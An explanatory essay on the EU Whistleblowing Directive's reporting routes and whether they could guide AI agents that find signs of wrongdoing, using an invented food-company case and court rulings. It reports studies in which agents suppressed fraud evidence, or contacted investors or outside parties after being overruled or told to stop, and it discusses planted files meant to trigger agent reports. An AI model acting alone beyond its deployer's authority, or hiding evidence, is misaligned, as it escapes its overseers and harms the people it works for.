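# The EU Whistleblowing Directive's three reporting routes as a rule for AI agents

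## What the Directive protects and in what order people may report

The EU Whistleblowing Directive protects people who learn of wrongdoing through their work and report it. Its formal title is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), and it entered into force on 16 December 2019. People can report by three routes: inside their organisation, to a public authority, or to the public, for example through the press. If they meet the Directive's conditions, their employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish them for reporting.

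Legislators wrote those routes for people, but the question of whom to tell now also arises for AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, files and a browser. An agent with access to a company's records can come across signs of wrongdoing much as a clerk can, and whoever writes its rules has to decide whom, if anyone, it may inform. The Directive is a natural place to look for an order of recipients, partly because legislators fought over that order before settling on something looser than a strict sequence.

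### What the law covers and whom it protects

An EU directive is a law that requires member states to achieve a result by a deadline. Each state passes its own rules to do this, so a worker in Lyon will normally rely on French legislation in court. The deadline for this Directive was 17 December 2021, but states had two more years to make companies with 50 to 249 workers set up internal reporting channels. The Directive sets minimum standards. A state may treat reporting persons better than the Directive requires, but it may not use the Directive as grounds for cutting protection it already gave.

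Article 2 limits the Directive to breaches of EU law in certain areas, so plenty of wrongdoing falls outside it. The areas are public procurement, financial services and money laundering, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and feed safety, animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. The Directive also covers harm to the EU's own financial interests, such as fraud against its budget, and breaches of internal market rules, including those on competition, state aid and corporate tax. States may extend their national laws to other matters. A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful under the listed rules or that defeats their purpose, so a tax scheme can count even if every step is formally legal. People may also report attempts to conceal a breach. Article 3 does not change the existing rules on classified information,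 legal and medical privilege, and the secrecy of judges' deliberations.

The choice of areas goes back to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, picked fields where enforcement needed strengthening, where under-reporting by insiders was a key part of the problem, and where breaches could seriously harm the public. In a 2017 survey, 81% of Europeans said they had not reported corruption they had experienced or witnessed. In a public consultation the same year, 85% of respondents thought that workers rarely or very rarely report threats to the public, because they fear the legal and financial consequences. This evidence of under-reporting was suggestive rather than conclusive, since the survey figure covers only corruption and the consultation recorded the opinions of people who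 chose to answer. A study for the Commission also estimated that the lack of whistleblower protection costs €5.8 to €9.6 billion a year in lost benefits in public procurement.

Article 4 of the Directive protects employees and civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. It also covers former staff, as well as job applicants who learn of a breach while being recruited. Some of the protection extends to colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, to "facilitators" who help the reporting person in confidence, and to companies that the reporting person owns or works for.

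Article 5 defines a reporting person as "a natural person", meaning a human individual rather than a company, who reports or publicly discloses information on breaches acquired through work. In recital 36, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union's legislators explain that such people need protection because they depend economically on whoever gives them work. The legislators saw no need for protection against retaliation where no such imbalance of power exists, as with an ordinary complainant or a bystander. Retaliation means unjustified detriment at work prompted by a report or public disclosure, and the examples in Article 19 include dismissal, a bad reference and a psychiatric referral.

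### Three routes in a loose order

Internal reporting is telling someone within the organisation, normally through its designated channel. External reporting is telling a competent authority, which a member state designates to receive reports and act on them. Public disclosure is making the information available in the public domain, and it is not limited to the press. The examples in recital 45 include social media posts and approaches to elected officials, civil society organisations and trade unions.

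The Directive's conditions mostly don't require people to use the three routes in order. Under Article 6, a person qualifies for protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the Directive's scope, and if they used one of the routes in accordance with the article that governs it. The preference for internal reporting is an instruction to governments. Under Article 7(2), member states "shall encourage" people to report internally before they report externally, but only where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation.

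Article 10 lets people use the external route "after having first reported through internal reporting channels, or by directly reporting" to an authority, so they do not have to report internally first. A worker who writes to the authority on the first day has the same protection as a colleague who raised the matter with the employer and waited months for a reply.

Only public disclosure carries extra conditions. Roughly, under Article 15, the person must already have reported to an authority without proper result, or must have reasonable grounds to think that the danger is pressing or that reporting to an authority would be unsafe or futile. A direct report to an authority meets the first condition, so nobody has to report internally before going public. The Directive only recommends reporting internally first.

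### How the order came about

For most of the negotiation, the draft Directive required people to report in a set order. The Commission's proposal of April 2018 required them, as a general rule, to report internally first. The Council, which is made up of member state governments, and the directly elected Parliament then had to agree on the law.

The Council of the European Union wanted to keep the obligation to report internally first. In a draft of 14 January 2019, one of several Council notes titled *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), its presidency argued that using the channels in order would get information to the people who could resolve a risk early. It would also spare organisations unjustified damage to their reputation from public disclosure. On 25 January the member states' ambassadors approved a negotiating text, and its Article 3bis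 provided that reporting persons "shall first" use the internal channel.

The exceptions to that rule were generous. A person could go straight to an authority and keep protection if no internal channel was available, or if they could not reasonably have known of one. Contractors, shareholders and others outside the workforce did not have to use the internal channel. A person could also go directly to an authority if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the risk of retaliation was high or that the organisation was unlikely to deal with the breach, or if another law entitled or required them to do so. A good lawyer could probably have fitted most serious cases into these exceptions, but workers would have needed that legal help, because anyone who went outside first without meeting an exception lost protection.

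Some governments objected to this. In statements attached to the January mandate of the Council of the European Union, Belgium asked for a free choice between the internal and external channels, arguing that the whistleblower is often in the best position to judge where a report should go, and Bulgaria recorded concerns about a "mandatory three-tiered reporting system". In the Council's progress report of 6 March, the presidency described the use of channels as the main political issue still open. The Council still wanted internal reporting first, with exceptions, while Parliament, like Belgium, wanted to leave the decision to the reporting person.

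The ambassadors at least partly gave way that same day. According to *Member States to allow limited negotiating flexibility on the Whistleblowers Directive*, by the Brussels news service Agence Europe, the presidency proposed relaxing the order if internal reporting was strongly encouraged. France, Austria and Hungary opposed any relaxation. A few days earlier, Parliament's lead negotiator had counted Germany, Italy and the Netherlands as part of a possible blocking minority, but they showed flexibility, and without them the minority did not form.

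Negotiators settled the remaining political issues at a final meeting on 11 March, and the Council of the European Union described the agreement in a note three days later. States would encourage people to use internal channels first, but the reporting person would choose the channel that suited the case and would keep their protection if they went directly to an authority. Parliament approved the Directive on 16 April by 591 votes to 29, with 33 abstentions, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Whistleblowers* (2019).

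The conditions for going public also changed, becoming stricter in one respect and looser in another. As worded, the January text would have protected someone who went to the press after reporting only internally without success, whereas the adopted Article 15 requires a report to an authority first. But Article 15 accepts an imminent danger to the public as a sufficient ground, while the January text also required a low prospect of the breach being addressed.

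Both sides in this argument thought it was usually best to report inside the organisation first. They disagreed about whether the legislator should list the exceptions or the worker should judge each situation. Anyone who uses the same reporting order for another purpose adopts both the agreed preference for internal reporting and a disputed rule about who decides the exceptions, and the arguments for the two are different.

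### Protection, duty and advice

The Directive protects people from retaliation by their employer if they have reasonable grounds for their report and make it through one of the three routes. The routes do not create a duty to report, which would normally carry a penalty for staying silent. They also do not offer advice on which recipient a particular person should try in a particular workplace.

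The Directive does not require individuals to report. Article 10 uses the word "shall", but it governs how people report externally, not whether they report. Article 23 shows this more clearly, because its penalties apply to those who hinder reports, retaliate, bring vexatious proceedings, reveal a reporting person's identity or knowingly report falsehoods, but not to those who stay silent. The Council's presidency had included a recital in its January draft stating that the law would create no additional reporting obligations. Where a duty exists, it comes from other EU or national law, for instance because reporting is part of someone's job or because the breach is a crime. Even the Council's "shall first" was a condition for protection. It applied only to people who had decided to report, and those who ignored it would have lost protection.

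Advice has a small place in the scheme. The encouragement in Article 7(2) is a general form of it, and Article 20 requires states to make independent information and advice on procedures and remedies available free of charge. The law protects a worker equally whether they report first to the compliance department or to the authority, but the sensible choice can depend on the workplace. An adviser could sensibly tell one worker to begin with the compliance department, but should probably tell another, whose compliance officer is the managing director's brother, to begin with the authority.

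These distinctions matter for an AI agent because a rule for an agent is an instruction. Rewriting "a person who does this is protected" as "the agent may do this" adds a permission that the legislators never wrote. Rewriting it as "the agent should do this" goes further and adds a command.

### An agent in a food company's records

An AI agent cannot be a reporting person or a facilitator, because Article 5 reserves both roles for natural persons. Companies can receive protection under Article 4, but only through their connection with a human who reported. Better drafting would not have changed the agent's position, because recital 36 justifies protection by the reporting person's economic vulnerability, and an agent has no wages or job reference to lose.

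Under Article 21, people who report in accordance with the Directive are not liable for breaking confidentiality if they had reasonable grounds to believe the report was necessary to reveal a breach. If an agent sends company files to an authority on its own initiative, there is no reporting person. The developer, the company that trained the model, would have no basis in the Directive for claiming this protection against the company whose files were sent. But an employee who reads the agent's findings at work and decides to report them can qualify for protection like anyone else.

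In an invented case, a food company with 400 workers in an EU member state is the deployer of an AI agent, meaning the organisation that puts it to work. The agent handles the company's records and has access to files, email and a browser. An employee in the quality department, the user, asks it to compile the quarter's contamination tests. The agent finds that results for several batches appear to have been altered. The company's register has lower figures than the laboratory's original files, and only the lower figures are within the legal limit. The agent cannot tell who changed the results or why, or whether the food has left the warehouse.

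The Directive would suit this case well if a human clerk had found the figures. Article 2 lists food safety, information about concealment is reportable, and a company of this size must have an internal channel. A clerk with reasonable grounds could use that channel or write directly to the food safety authority, and would be protected either way. It would be harder to qualify for protection after going to a newspaper. The Directive would not require the clerk to make any of these reports. It does not cover the agent, even though the agent has the same figures.

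A rule for AI agents could still borrow the Directive's order of recipients, but whether it should depends on which of the reasons for that order still apply when the reporter is an AI agent. The reasons for reporting internally first mostly do. The European Union's legislators wanted information to quickly reach those closest to the problem, who can investigate and have the power to fix it (recital 47). A quality director can hold back a batch the same night, whoever raised the alarm. The Council's concern about unjustified damage to reputations also applies, perhaps more strongly, because the agent cannot tell a fraud from a legitimate retest.

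The reasons for letting the reporter choose a route are weaker for an AI agent. Parliament thought workers were best placed to judge which route to use, and Belgium thought a free choice protected them better. An agent needs no such protection, and it may know nothing about the company beyond the folders it has opened. On this point, the Council's rejected draft, which put internal reporting first and listed exceptions, may be a better model for an agent's rule than the adopted law. The rule would drop the exception for retaliation but would have to keep the one for breaches unlikely to be addressed, because the person who altered the results may also read the internal reports.

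## Deciding whether there is something to report

A worker who finds something odd in the records has to decide whether it amounts to a breach before deciding whom to tell. The Directive sets the same fairly low threshold of belief for all three routes. For an AI agent, the first decision may matter more than the choice of route, because an agent that works through thousands of files will find many oddities, most of them innocent.

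### How sure a person has to be

Under Article 5, the information that people may report includes "reasonable suspicions" about breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen. Article 6(1)(a) adds that the person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it. Recital 32 ties this test to the circumstances and the information available to the person at the time. A person does not lose protection just because an investigation later finds nothing.

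The two provisions are a little awkward to combine, since it is odd to ask whether a suspicion is true. The natural solution is to separate what the person saw from what they infer. A clerk might report that two sets of test results differ and that someone may have changed one of them. The clerk needs good reason to think that the results differ, but the tampering can remain a suspicion as long as it is reasonable. Recital 43 supports this reading, since it extends protection to people who raise reasonable concerns without positive evidence and withholds it from those who pass on unsubstantiated rumours or hearsay.

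A person who makes an honest mistake in a report is still protected, and under recital 32 the person's motives for reporting are irrelevant. A clerk who reports the quality director out of spite has the same protection as one who does so out of concern for customers, if both have the same grounds for their reports.

Article 23(2) requires member states to penalize people who knowingly make false reports and to provide for compensation for the resulting damage. Someone who sincerely reports a breach on flimsy grounds loses the Directive's protection, but the Directive does not call for a penalty. Article 22 guarantees the accused the presumption of innocence and a hearing, and it requires authorities to protect their identity during the investigation.

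This system relies partly on deterrence. People with weak evidence often keep quiet because they could lose their jobs, and people who invent a breach can be penalized. The same fear silences many people with good evidence, but it also prevents some bad reports that someone would otherwise have to read. An agent has no job to lose and pays no fines, so the threshold in its instructions has to filter out bad reports on its own.

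### A doctor who did not check the paper files

The Directive contains no rule on how much a person must check before reporting. The European Court of Human Rights decided *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021) on that question. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is not an EU body, but the EU's legislators drew on its case law when they wrote the Directive (recital 31).

Lothar Gawlik was deputy chief physician for internal medicine at Liechtenstein's only public hospital. In September 2014, after another doctor mentioned an unusual rise in deaths, he searched the electronic patient files and found four patients who had died after receiving morphine. He concluded that his superior, the chief physician, had practised active euthanasia. The same day he told the president of a parliamentary control committee, and two days later he filed a criminal complaint. He then searched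 further and added six more patients.

Gawlik knew that the electronic files were incomplete. The paper files recorded the pain and breathing difficulties that explained the morphine, and he could have read them at any time. The vice-president of the hospital's board, a Swiss expert working for the hospital and an Austrian expert working for the investigating judge all read them and concluded that there had been no euthanasia. The hospital dismissed Gawlik without notice.

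Liechtenstein's courts disagreed about the dismissal. The Court of Appeal found it unjustified, partly because the suspected offence was so serious and both outside recipients had a duty of confidentiality. The Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court ruled against Gawlik because he had not verified his suspicion. He then argued at the European Court of Human Rights that the dismissal had violated his freedom of expression, and seven judges unanimously rejected the claim.

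The judges accepted much of Gawlik's case. They agreed that the information was of considerable public interest, that he believed it, and that dismissal without notice was the harshest sanction available and bound to discourage others. They also agreed that he could not be expected to go first to the man he suspected, but left open whether he should have gone to the hospital's director or board. They accepted that a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong can still deserve protection, but the person must first check, as carefully as the situation allows, that the information is accurate and reliable. The judges understood why Gawlik thought the matter was urgent, but the accusation was grave and reading the paper files would not have taken long.

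The German association Whistleblower-Netzwerk called the duty to investigate unreasonable in *Offener Brief an die Große Kammer des EGMR* (2021), an open letter to the court's Grand Chamber. Gawlik had asked the Grand Chamber to take the case, but it refused, as the association reported in *Abgelehnt* ("Rejected"). Gawlik had argued that his employer would have noticed him looking through the paper files. That is a fair worry for a person, because searching for proof may expose them before they report anything.

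The worry mostly disappears for an agent, which can read a second set of files in seconds and does not risk dismissal. But an agent should check only what it has permission to check. If it was asked to compile test results, it should not open the quality director's mailbox to strengthen a suspicion. A sensible rule would have it make the easy checks within its task and then state plainly what it could not check.

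Even if the Directive covered the alleged offence, Gawlik might not have had "reasonable grounds" in the Directive's sense. Recital 32 refers to the information available to the person, which could include a file they chose not to open. The European Court of Human Rights cited Council of Europe guidelines that use the reasonable-grounds standard, and treated them as reflecting the same approach as its own duty to verify. Anyone applying the standard to an AI agent should probably assume that it requires easy checks.

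The judges also noted that, although the prosecutor had a duty of confidentiality, the police seized files at the hospital after the complaint and the story reached the newspapers and radio, "quite predictably" given the accusation. The board's vice-president produced a first report on the patients' treatment eight days after the complaint. Asking the director might have settled the matter about as fast, with much less damage to the chief physician.

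### Stricter standards for outside recipients

British law requires a stronger belief when a worker reports outside the organisation. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker who tells their employer must reasonably believe that the information "tends to show" a wrong, such as a crime or a danger to someone's health, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. To report to a regulator under section 43F, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information, and any allegation in it, is "substantially true". Sections 43G and 43H, which cover wider disclosures, such as to the press, keep that standard of belief and add other conditions, including that the worker is not acting for personal gain and that the disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances.

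The Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), a consolidated text of the Irish statute, has the same step in almost the same words. Ireland amended the Act to comply with the Directive but kept the phrase "substantially true" for reports to national authorities. In 2023 it added a section on reports to EU bodies, which uses the Directive's own wording. An Irish worker may therefore need a firmer belief to report to a regulator in Dublin than to an EU agency. This difference is hard to reconcile with the Directive, which protects reasonable suspicions on every route, although the Irish Act reduces it by presuming that a disclosure qualifies for protection until someone proves otherwise.

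The stricter wording can determine whether a worker is protected. *Muchesa v Central and Cecil Housing Care Support*, by the trade union law firm Thompsons, describes a worker who complained to four outside bodies, including the care inspectorate, about the treatment of residents. The tribunal denied her protection because it found that she did not reasonably believe her complaints were true, and she lost her appeal.

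A British appeal tribunal explained the test further in 2026, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Jackson v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police*. Peter Jackson, a former detective chief inspector, had sent the police complaints commission three long reports alleging cronyism and serious failures by colleagues. He argued that selected passages were 19 separate disclosures. After a 102-day hearing, the employment tribunal found that none of them qualified, and the appeal tribunal upheld the decision. The solicitor Chowdhury explains in *Whistleblowers and reports to regulators* that Jackson needed a reasonable belief that every allegation in each disclosure was substantially true, not just the general gist, and that he could not cut out the weak parts afterwards. The tribunal assessed this by the substance of the allegations, without applying a percentage.

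A standard that is stricter for reports that leave the company may suit an agent better than the Directive's single standard. An agent will typically find a discrepancy without an explanation. That often "tends to show" a breach, but it seldom gives good reason to think that an allegation of fraud is substantially true. A single low threshold would send weak accusations to the authorities, while a single high one would keep the agent silent about things that a colleague with the right file could clear up in five minutes. With two standards, the agent could raise a doubt inside the company on limited evidence but would need much more before reporting outside it. *Jackson* also suggests that the agent should leave out of its report anything it cannot support, including guesses about who is to blame.

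A high standard for outside reports helps wrongdoers who hide the proof. This is a serious objection to applying the standard to people, since a worker may have good reason to be alarmed but still not be sure. The objection is weaker for an agent as long as an honest employee sees the same discrepancy, because that person can report it under the Directive's lower standard.

### What the agent can check in the food company

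In the invented food company, the register shows lower contamination figures than the laboratory's original files. Without straying from its task, the agent can confirm that both figures refer to the same batch, sample and unit, and look for a retest or a note in the register's change history. It can also compare the two sets of figures for batches that passed the first time, since a unit error or a faulty import would probably have changed those as well. If the figures differ only where the original was over the limit, and the new figure is always under it, tampering becomes more likely.

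But an ordinary retesting policy would produce much the same pattern, because companies have little reason to retest a batch that has passed. To tell the two apart, the agent needs the retest records, which may be in a laboratory system it cannot open or in a paper binder. Gawlik knew that his files were incomplete, but an agent may have no sign that a second set exists, so finding no explanation in its folders is weak evidence that none exists. Its report should list what it looked for and did not find.

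Someone may also have planted the evidence. A person with a grudge against the quality director could edit one spreadsheet and wait for the agent to read it. They could first test versions of the spreadsheet on another copy of the same model until one produced a report. The Directive's penalty for false reports might not apply to them, because Article 23(2) covers reporting persons and they would have reported nothing. Other laws on forgery or defamation might apply. The agent's best defence is a second source that the same person could not easily have changed, such as the laboratory's own copy. If a document contains instructions to alert the authorities, the agent should treat the finding as less credible.

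The company might be part of a test. Developers test agents in made-up workplaces with made-up wrongdoing, and a well-built test can look like an ordinary office to the agent. An agent that mistakes the test for reality and has a working email account could report the made-up wrongdoing to a real authority. Treating every suspicious folder as a test is as bad, because the agent will then ignore real wrongdoing. The agent can raise the matter internally without first settling whether the company is real. If it is a test, the people running it will recognise the scenario, and if the company is real, someone there can look for the missing records.

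### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an agent that checks carefully may raise mostly false alarms if breaches are rare among its tasks. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000,000 tasks, 100 of which involve a real breach. It flags 90 of those 100, along with 0.1% of the remaining 999,900 tasks, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,090 flags, only 90, or about 8%, are correct. The share is this low because innocent tasks outnumber the others by about 10,000 to one, so even a 0.1% error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. If every flag went straight to an authority, about 92% of the reports would describe a breach that had not happened.

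Courts do not usually attach a percentage to reasonable suspicion. An 8% chance that someone falsified contamination results might well justify asking the quality department about them, but it would be a poor basis for accusing the company to the food safety authority.

Now suppose that a reviewer inside the company reads every flag, keeps 90% of the true ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the false ones. The reviewer passes on 81 true flags and 50 false ones, so about 62% are right. But the reviewer has to read 1,090 flags and wrongly rejects nine real breaches, in addition to the ten that the agent missed.

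The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of tasks that involve a real breach. In the table below, the agent and the reviewer are equally accurate in every row.

| Real breaches per 1,000,000 tasks | Flags that are right | Right after internal review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 14% |
| 100 | 8% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 99% |

The agent is 900 times as likely to flag a task with a breach as one without (90% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds of a breach by 900. A review that confirms the flag multiplies them by another 18 (90% divided by 5%). Starting odds of about 1 to 10,000 become 0.09 to 1 after the flag and 1.62 to 1 after the review. Without a review, flags are right half the time only if about one task in 900 involves a breach.

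An agent that audits accounts already under suspicion might encounter breaches at that rate or higher. One that books travel and compiles routine reports probably encounters them less often, so the same flag from it deserves less trust. The true rate in ordinary office work is hard to know because undetected breaches aren't counted. Whoever writes the rule should therefore be wary of any threshold that is safe only if breaches are common.

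Reducing false alarms also raises the share of correct flags far more than catching the last few breaches does. If the agent in the first example caught all 100 breaches, the share would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent tasks instead of 0.1%, the share would rise to 47%. Checks such as looking for the retest are therefore valuable, even if they occasionally lead the agent to drop a real case.

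The reviewer's contribution depends on seeing something the agent could not, which may not happen in practice. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary and the same incomplete files will tend to repeat the agent's mistakes. If the reviewer kept half of the false flags instead of 5%, 81 true flags would go forward with 500 false ones, and only 14% of the flags sent forward would be right. At Gawlik's hospital, the internal review worked because the board's vice-president opened the paper files.

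## Reporting inside the organisation

When the agent at the food company still cannot explain the lower figures after its checks, someone else has to look at them. The Directive requires a company with 400 workers to keep a reporting channel for a worker in that position and to reply by a deadline. An agent could use the same channel, but who counts as "inside" is less obvious for an agent, and its session will usually end before anyone reads the report.

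### What companies have to provide

Under Article 8, member states must make private organisations with 50 or more workers set up channels for internal reporting. Firms covered by certain other EU rules, notably those on financial services and money laundering, need a channel whatever their size. Public bodies need one too, although states may exempt the smallest. The channel can be post, a complaint box, an online platform or a telephone hotline, as long as the reporting person's identity stays confidential (Recital 53).

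Under Article 9, the organisation must acknowledge the report within seven days and choose an impartial person or department to follow it up. "Follow-up" means assessing whether the allegation is accurate and, where relevant, dealing with the breach. The same person or department keeps in touch with the reporting person, asks for more information where necessary, and gives feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. The feedback must cover what the organisation has done or plans to do, and why. If a company receives a report on 1 March and acknowledges it on 8 March, it has until 8 June to give feedback. The deadline is the same if it never sends an acknowledgment.

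These deadlines are for answering the reporting person. Customers would have eaten a contaminated batch long before June, so a company that lets an agent use its channel should set a much shorter deadline for looking at safety reports.

Confidentiality covers both the person who makes a report and anyone it mentions. Article 16 also protects any information from which someone could deduce the reporting person's identity. Article 18 requires the organisation to record every report and to keep the record no longer than necessary.

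A company may run its internal reporting channel itself or, under Article 8(5), have a third party run it. Recital 54 mentions reporting platforms, outside lawyers, auditors, and trade union or employee representatives. The European Commission's *Minutes of the sixth meeting of the Commission expert group* (2021) set out its advice to governments on the limits of outsourcing. The third party must have no affiliation with the company, and its contract with the company must guarantee independence and confidentiality. The third party may receive reports, and a law firm or auditor may also investigate them, but the company must deal with the breach itself. If the third party breaks those guarantees, both it and the company are responsible.

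A parent company is therefore not a third party. In a letter of 29 June, the European Commission (2021) rejected a request to let corporate groups rely on a central system alone. Each legal entity with 50 or more workers needs its own channel. The parent may offer another, and workers may choose between them. National law does not always follow this reading. Germany, for example, allows a group-level solution, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share resources for receiving and investigating reports, but the food company has 400 workers and so cannot.

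### Who is inside for an agent

Article 5 defines internal reporting as communication within a legal entity. A human clerk knows who the employer is, so the boundary is fairly clear. It is harder to draw for an agent, which works for a user within a deployer's systems and runs on a model that a developer trained and may still host.

In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent as having at least two masters. The "producer" can monitor and change both the agent's behaviour and its internal workings. The user sees only the behaviour, but shares the agent's surroundings, which the producer may not. The paper proposes that reports about the producer go first to internal compliance, then to an independent auditor, then to a regulator. But it defines the producer as the "deploying/making organisation", which treats the company that makes the agent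 and the company that deploys it as one. At the food company, internal compliance could therefore mean its own compliance office or a team at the AI company that made the agent.

The deployer is the better boundary, because its staff can find the retest records and hold back the food. "Inside" should therefore mean the people the deployer has authorised to receive the information. The developer counts as inside only when it is also the deployer, as when an AI company uses its own agent for research.

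Telling the user is usually the first step. The user asked for the contamination tests, so pointing out that two sets of figures disagree is part of the task. Someone in the quality department may know about a retest, and if there was none, they can report the matter themselves. But the user may also be busy, junior or involved in the problem.

The compliance office is further from the laboratory but has the authority to investigate. The agent should report to it next if the discrepancy is serious and the user cannot explain it. If the agent reported every oddity, the office would receive a lot of false alarms, many of which the user could have cleared up in one sentence.

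The compliance office must also be willing to accept reports from software. Article 8(2) requires companies to open the channel to their workers and allows them to open it to others, such as contractors. It does not mention AI agents. The duties to acknowledge reports and give feedback apply only to reporting persons, who are human. The deployer can still extend the same procedure to its agent, but it should decide beforehand what the office will do with the agent's reports, or staff may not know how to handle them. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, a commentary for compliance officers, asks whether they would go back to the agent for more evidence.

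### A hotline run by the developer

A developer might want its agents to report suspected wrongdoing to the developer's own hotline. This does not clearly fit any of the Directive's three routes. Internal reporting stays within a legal entity, and the developer is normally a separate company. The report would not count as external reporting because the developer is not a competent authority, and it would not be a public disclosure because the message is private.

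The hotline could be a third-party channel only if the deployer had hired the developer to run it under a contract that contained the necessary guarantees. Ordinary terms for using a model would probably not be enough. Without such a contract, even a human clerk who sent the figures to the developer would probably not be protected, because Article 6 protects only people who use one of the three routes.

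The food company gave the agent access to its files for a task. If the agent forwards them to the developer's hotline, it discloses them to an outside company, and the exemption from liability in Article 21 covers only human reporters and those connected with them. The food company may in turn have broken promises of confidentiality to suppliers or to staff named in the files. The developer's servers may already process the same files, but permission to process them to run the model does not normally allow the developer's employees to read them as evidence. A deployer that expected its files to be forwarded would keep sensitive records away from the agent, and the agent would then find less wrongdoing.

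A developer's hotline would be most useful where the deployer's own managers are corrupt. But the developer cannot check the records in the food company's laboratory. It would have to ask the company about the figures or pass them to an authority, which would be a slower form of external reporting. A rule for agents should therefore treat a report to the developer as external, unless the deployer has agreed to such reports. The developer can still receive reports about the model itself, such as that it keeps mistaking retests for fraud, as long as they leave out the deployer's data.

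### When the user or the management is the suspect

If the user in the quality department changed the figures, telling them first would give them time to change the laboratory's files as well. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers*, which proposes reporting channels for agents inside AI companies, gives a similar example. A research agent discovers that its user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and switched off the alerts. The agent reports this through the company's internal channel without telling the user. When deciding whether to tell a user, the agent would consider whether they are the source of the problem, might accidentally tip off the wrongdoer, or have context that the agent lacks.

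In another example from the essay, the agent finishes the user's legitimate task and avoids any visible change in behaviour. That would not work at the food company, because the task is to compile the test results. An honest table with both the higher and lower figures would alert the user, and a table with only the lower ones would help the fraud. The agent should report to the compliance office first and then give the user an accurate table. If the user asks about a report, the agent can decline to discuss it but should not deny making one.

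*AIs as Whistleblowers* also proposes a private workspace that the user cannot see but reviewers and monitoring systems can. The essay acknowledges that a misaligned agent could use this workspace to scheme. At the food company, a write-only form to the compliance office would serve the same purpose with less risk, because the agent could not keep private notes there.

The report should list file names, versions and times so that the compliance office can secure backups before anyone edits the files. The agent should not make private copies, and it should refuse to delete or alter the originals. Developers cannot assume that an agent will refuse. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) tested 16 recent models in a scenario, and most chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm for the company's profit.

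A company may also be so small that the suspect is the management. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a founder was closing his startup and had an agent on his laptop write to investors. In one run, the agent found signs that he had moved $35,000 to his own account and left it out of the figures. It told the lawyer handling the closure and later, after the founder had told it to stop, warned the investors. The lawyer was arguably inside the organisation because she had to approve the figures before the founder sent them, but nobody had made her a reporting channel. The investors were clearly outside it. Lynch and colleagues thought it safer for the agent to refuse further help, because it could be wrong about the founder and could not take the messages back.

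Recital 56 requires whoever handles reports to be independent and free of conflicts of interest, but lets smaller organisations give the job to someone with another role, such as the chief financial officer. That arrangement works badly if the report is about the accounts. In its letter, the European Commission expects workers to turn to the parent company or an authority when a subsidiary's management is involved. An agent's rule can adopt the first option by naming a second recipient who does not answer to the first, such as a board member or the parent's compliance office. The deployer would need to approve that recipient in advance.

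An agent may raise a concern at every level inside an organisation and still be overruled. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an agent at a fictional version of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that a safety result due for publication conflicted with an older test. It told the evaluations lead, then the team lead, then the company's leadership, which replied that it had seen the files and was confident in the result. After the launch, the evaluations lead resigned and the older files disappeared from the shared drive. The agent then tried to contact outside researchers. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), the leader who overruled the agent was a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

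The researchers built the scenario to look for such failures, so it is weak evidence of how often they occur. But it does illustrate a gap in the procedure, because the answer came from the person who had decided to go ahead with the launch. The Directive would have required an impartial person to follow up the report, though not to agree with the agent. An agent that treats every disagreement as a failed channel will eventually report outside the organisation in cases where the managers were right.

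### When the agent has no channel

An agent may lack an internal channel because the company has fewer than 50 workers and no duty to set one up, or because nobody connected the agent to the existing one. Recital 51 of the Directive confirms that people in a company without a channel may report to an authority. But the Directive lets people do that even when their company has a channel, so a missing channel gives them no special permission, and it should not give an agent any either.

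The absence of an internal reporting channel is weak evidence that an organisation has bad intent. Radical Compliance discusses a test in which Claude, working for a fictional drug company, wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration. The commentary raises the possibility that the testers never offered Claude an internal hotline, which any sizeable drug company would have. An agent in that position may know only that its tools don't include a hotline.

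The agent can look a little further for a reporting channel, because Article 9 requires companies to provide clear information about reporting to authorities, and recital 59 extends this to their internal procedures and suggests publishing it on a website. If the agent finds a compliance address there and is allowed to email colleagues, it can reasonably write to that address. Otherwise it can tell the user. If the user is the suspect, it can instead decline the part of the task that would further the breach and say why. *AIs as Whistleblowers* leaves open whether an agent with no approved channel should contact someone outside, such as the police.

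If the agent stops there when the user is guilty and it can reach nobody else, its refusal may be the only result, and the user can finish the job by hand. A developer could remedy this by refusing to activate an agent with access to company records until the deployer has named someone to receive its reports and a substitute. A company with ten workers could name its outside accountant. This is much easier than teaching the agent to guess correctly, in the middle of a task, why nobody gave it a channel.

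### Following up after the session has ended

Under the Directive, the reporting person stays involved after reporting. They may be asked questions, although recital 57 does not oblige them to answer. They also receive feedback, and if they decide it isn't good enough, they can go to an authority. According to the European Commission's letter, if only another company in the group can solve the problem, the person handling the report should ask for the reporter's agreement before passing it on.

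All this depends on the reporter still being there in June. The food company's agent may finish its table in ten minutes and keep no memory of it. If the compliance office replies the next morning, there may be no session left to receive the message. If the office starts a new session with the same model, that session has only the information the office gives it. If asked why the agent suspected tampering, it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original report. Later sessions might also find the same discrepancy and report it again, so one altered spreadsheet could lead to thirty reports.

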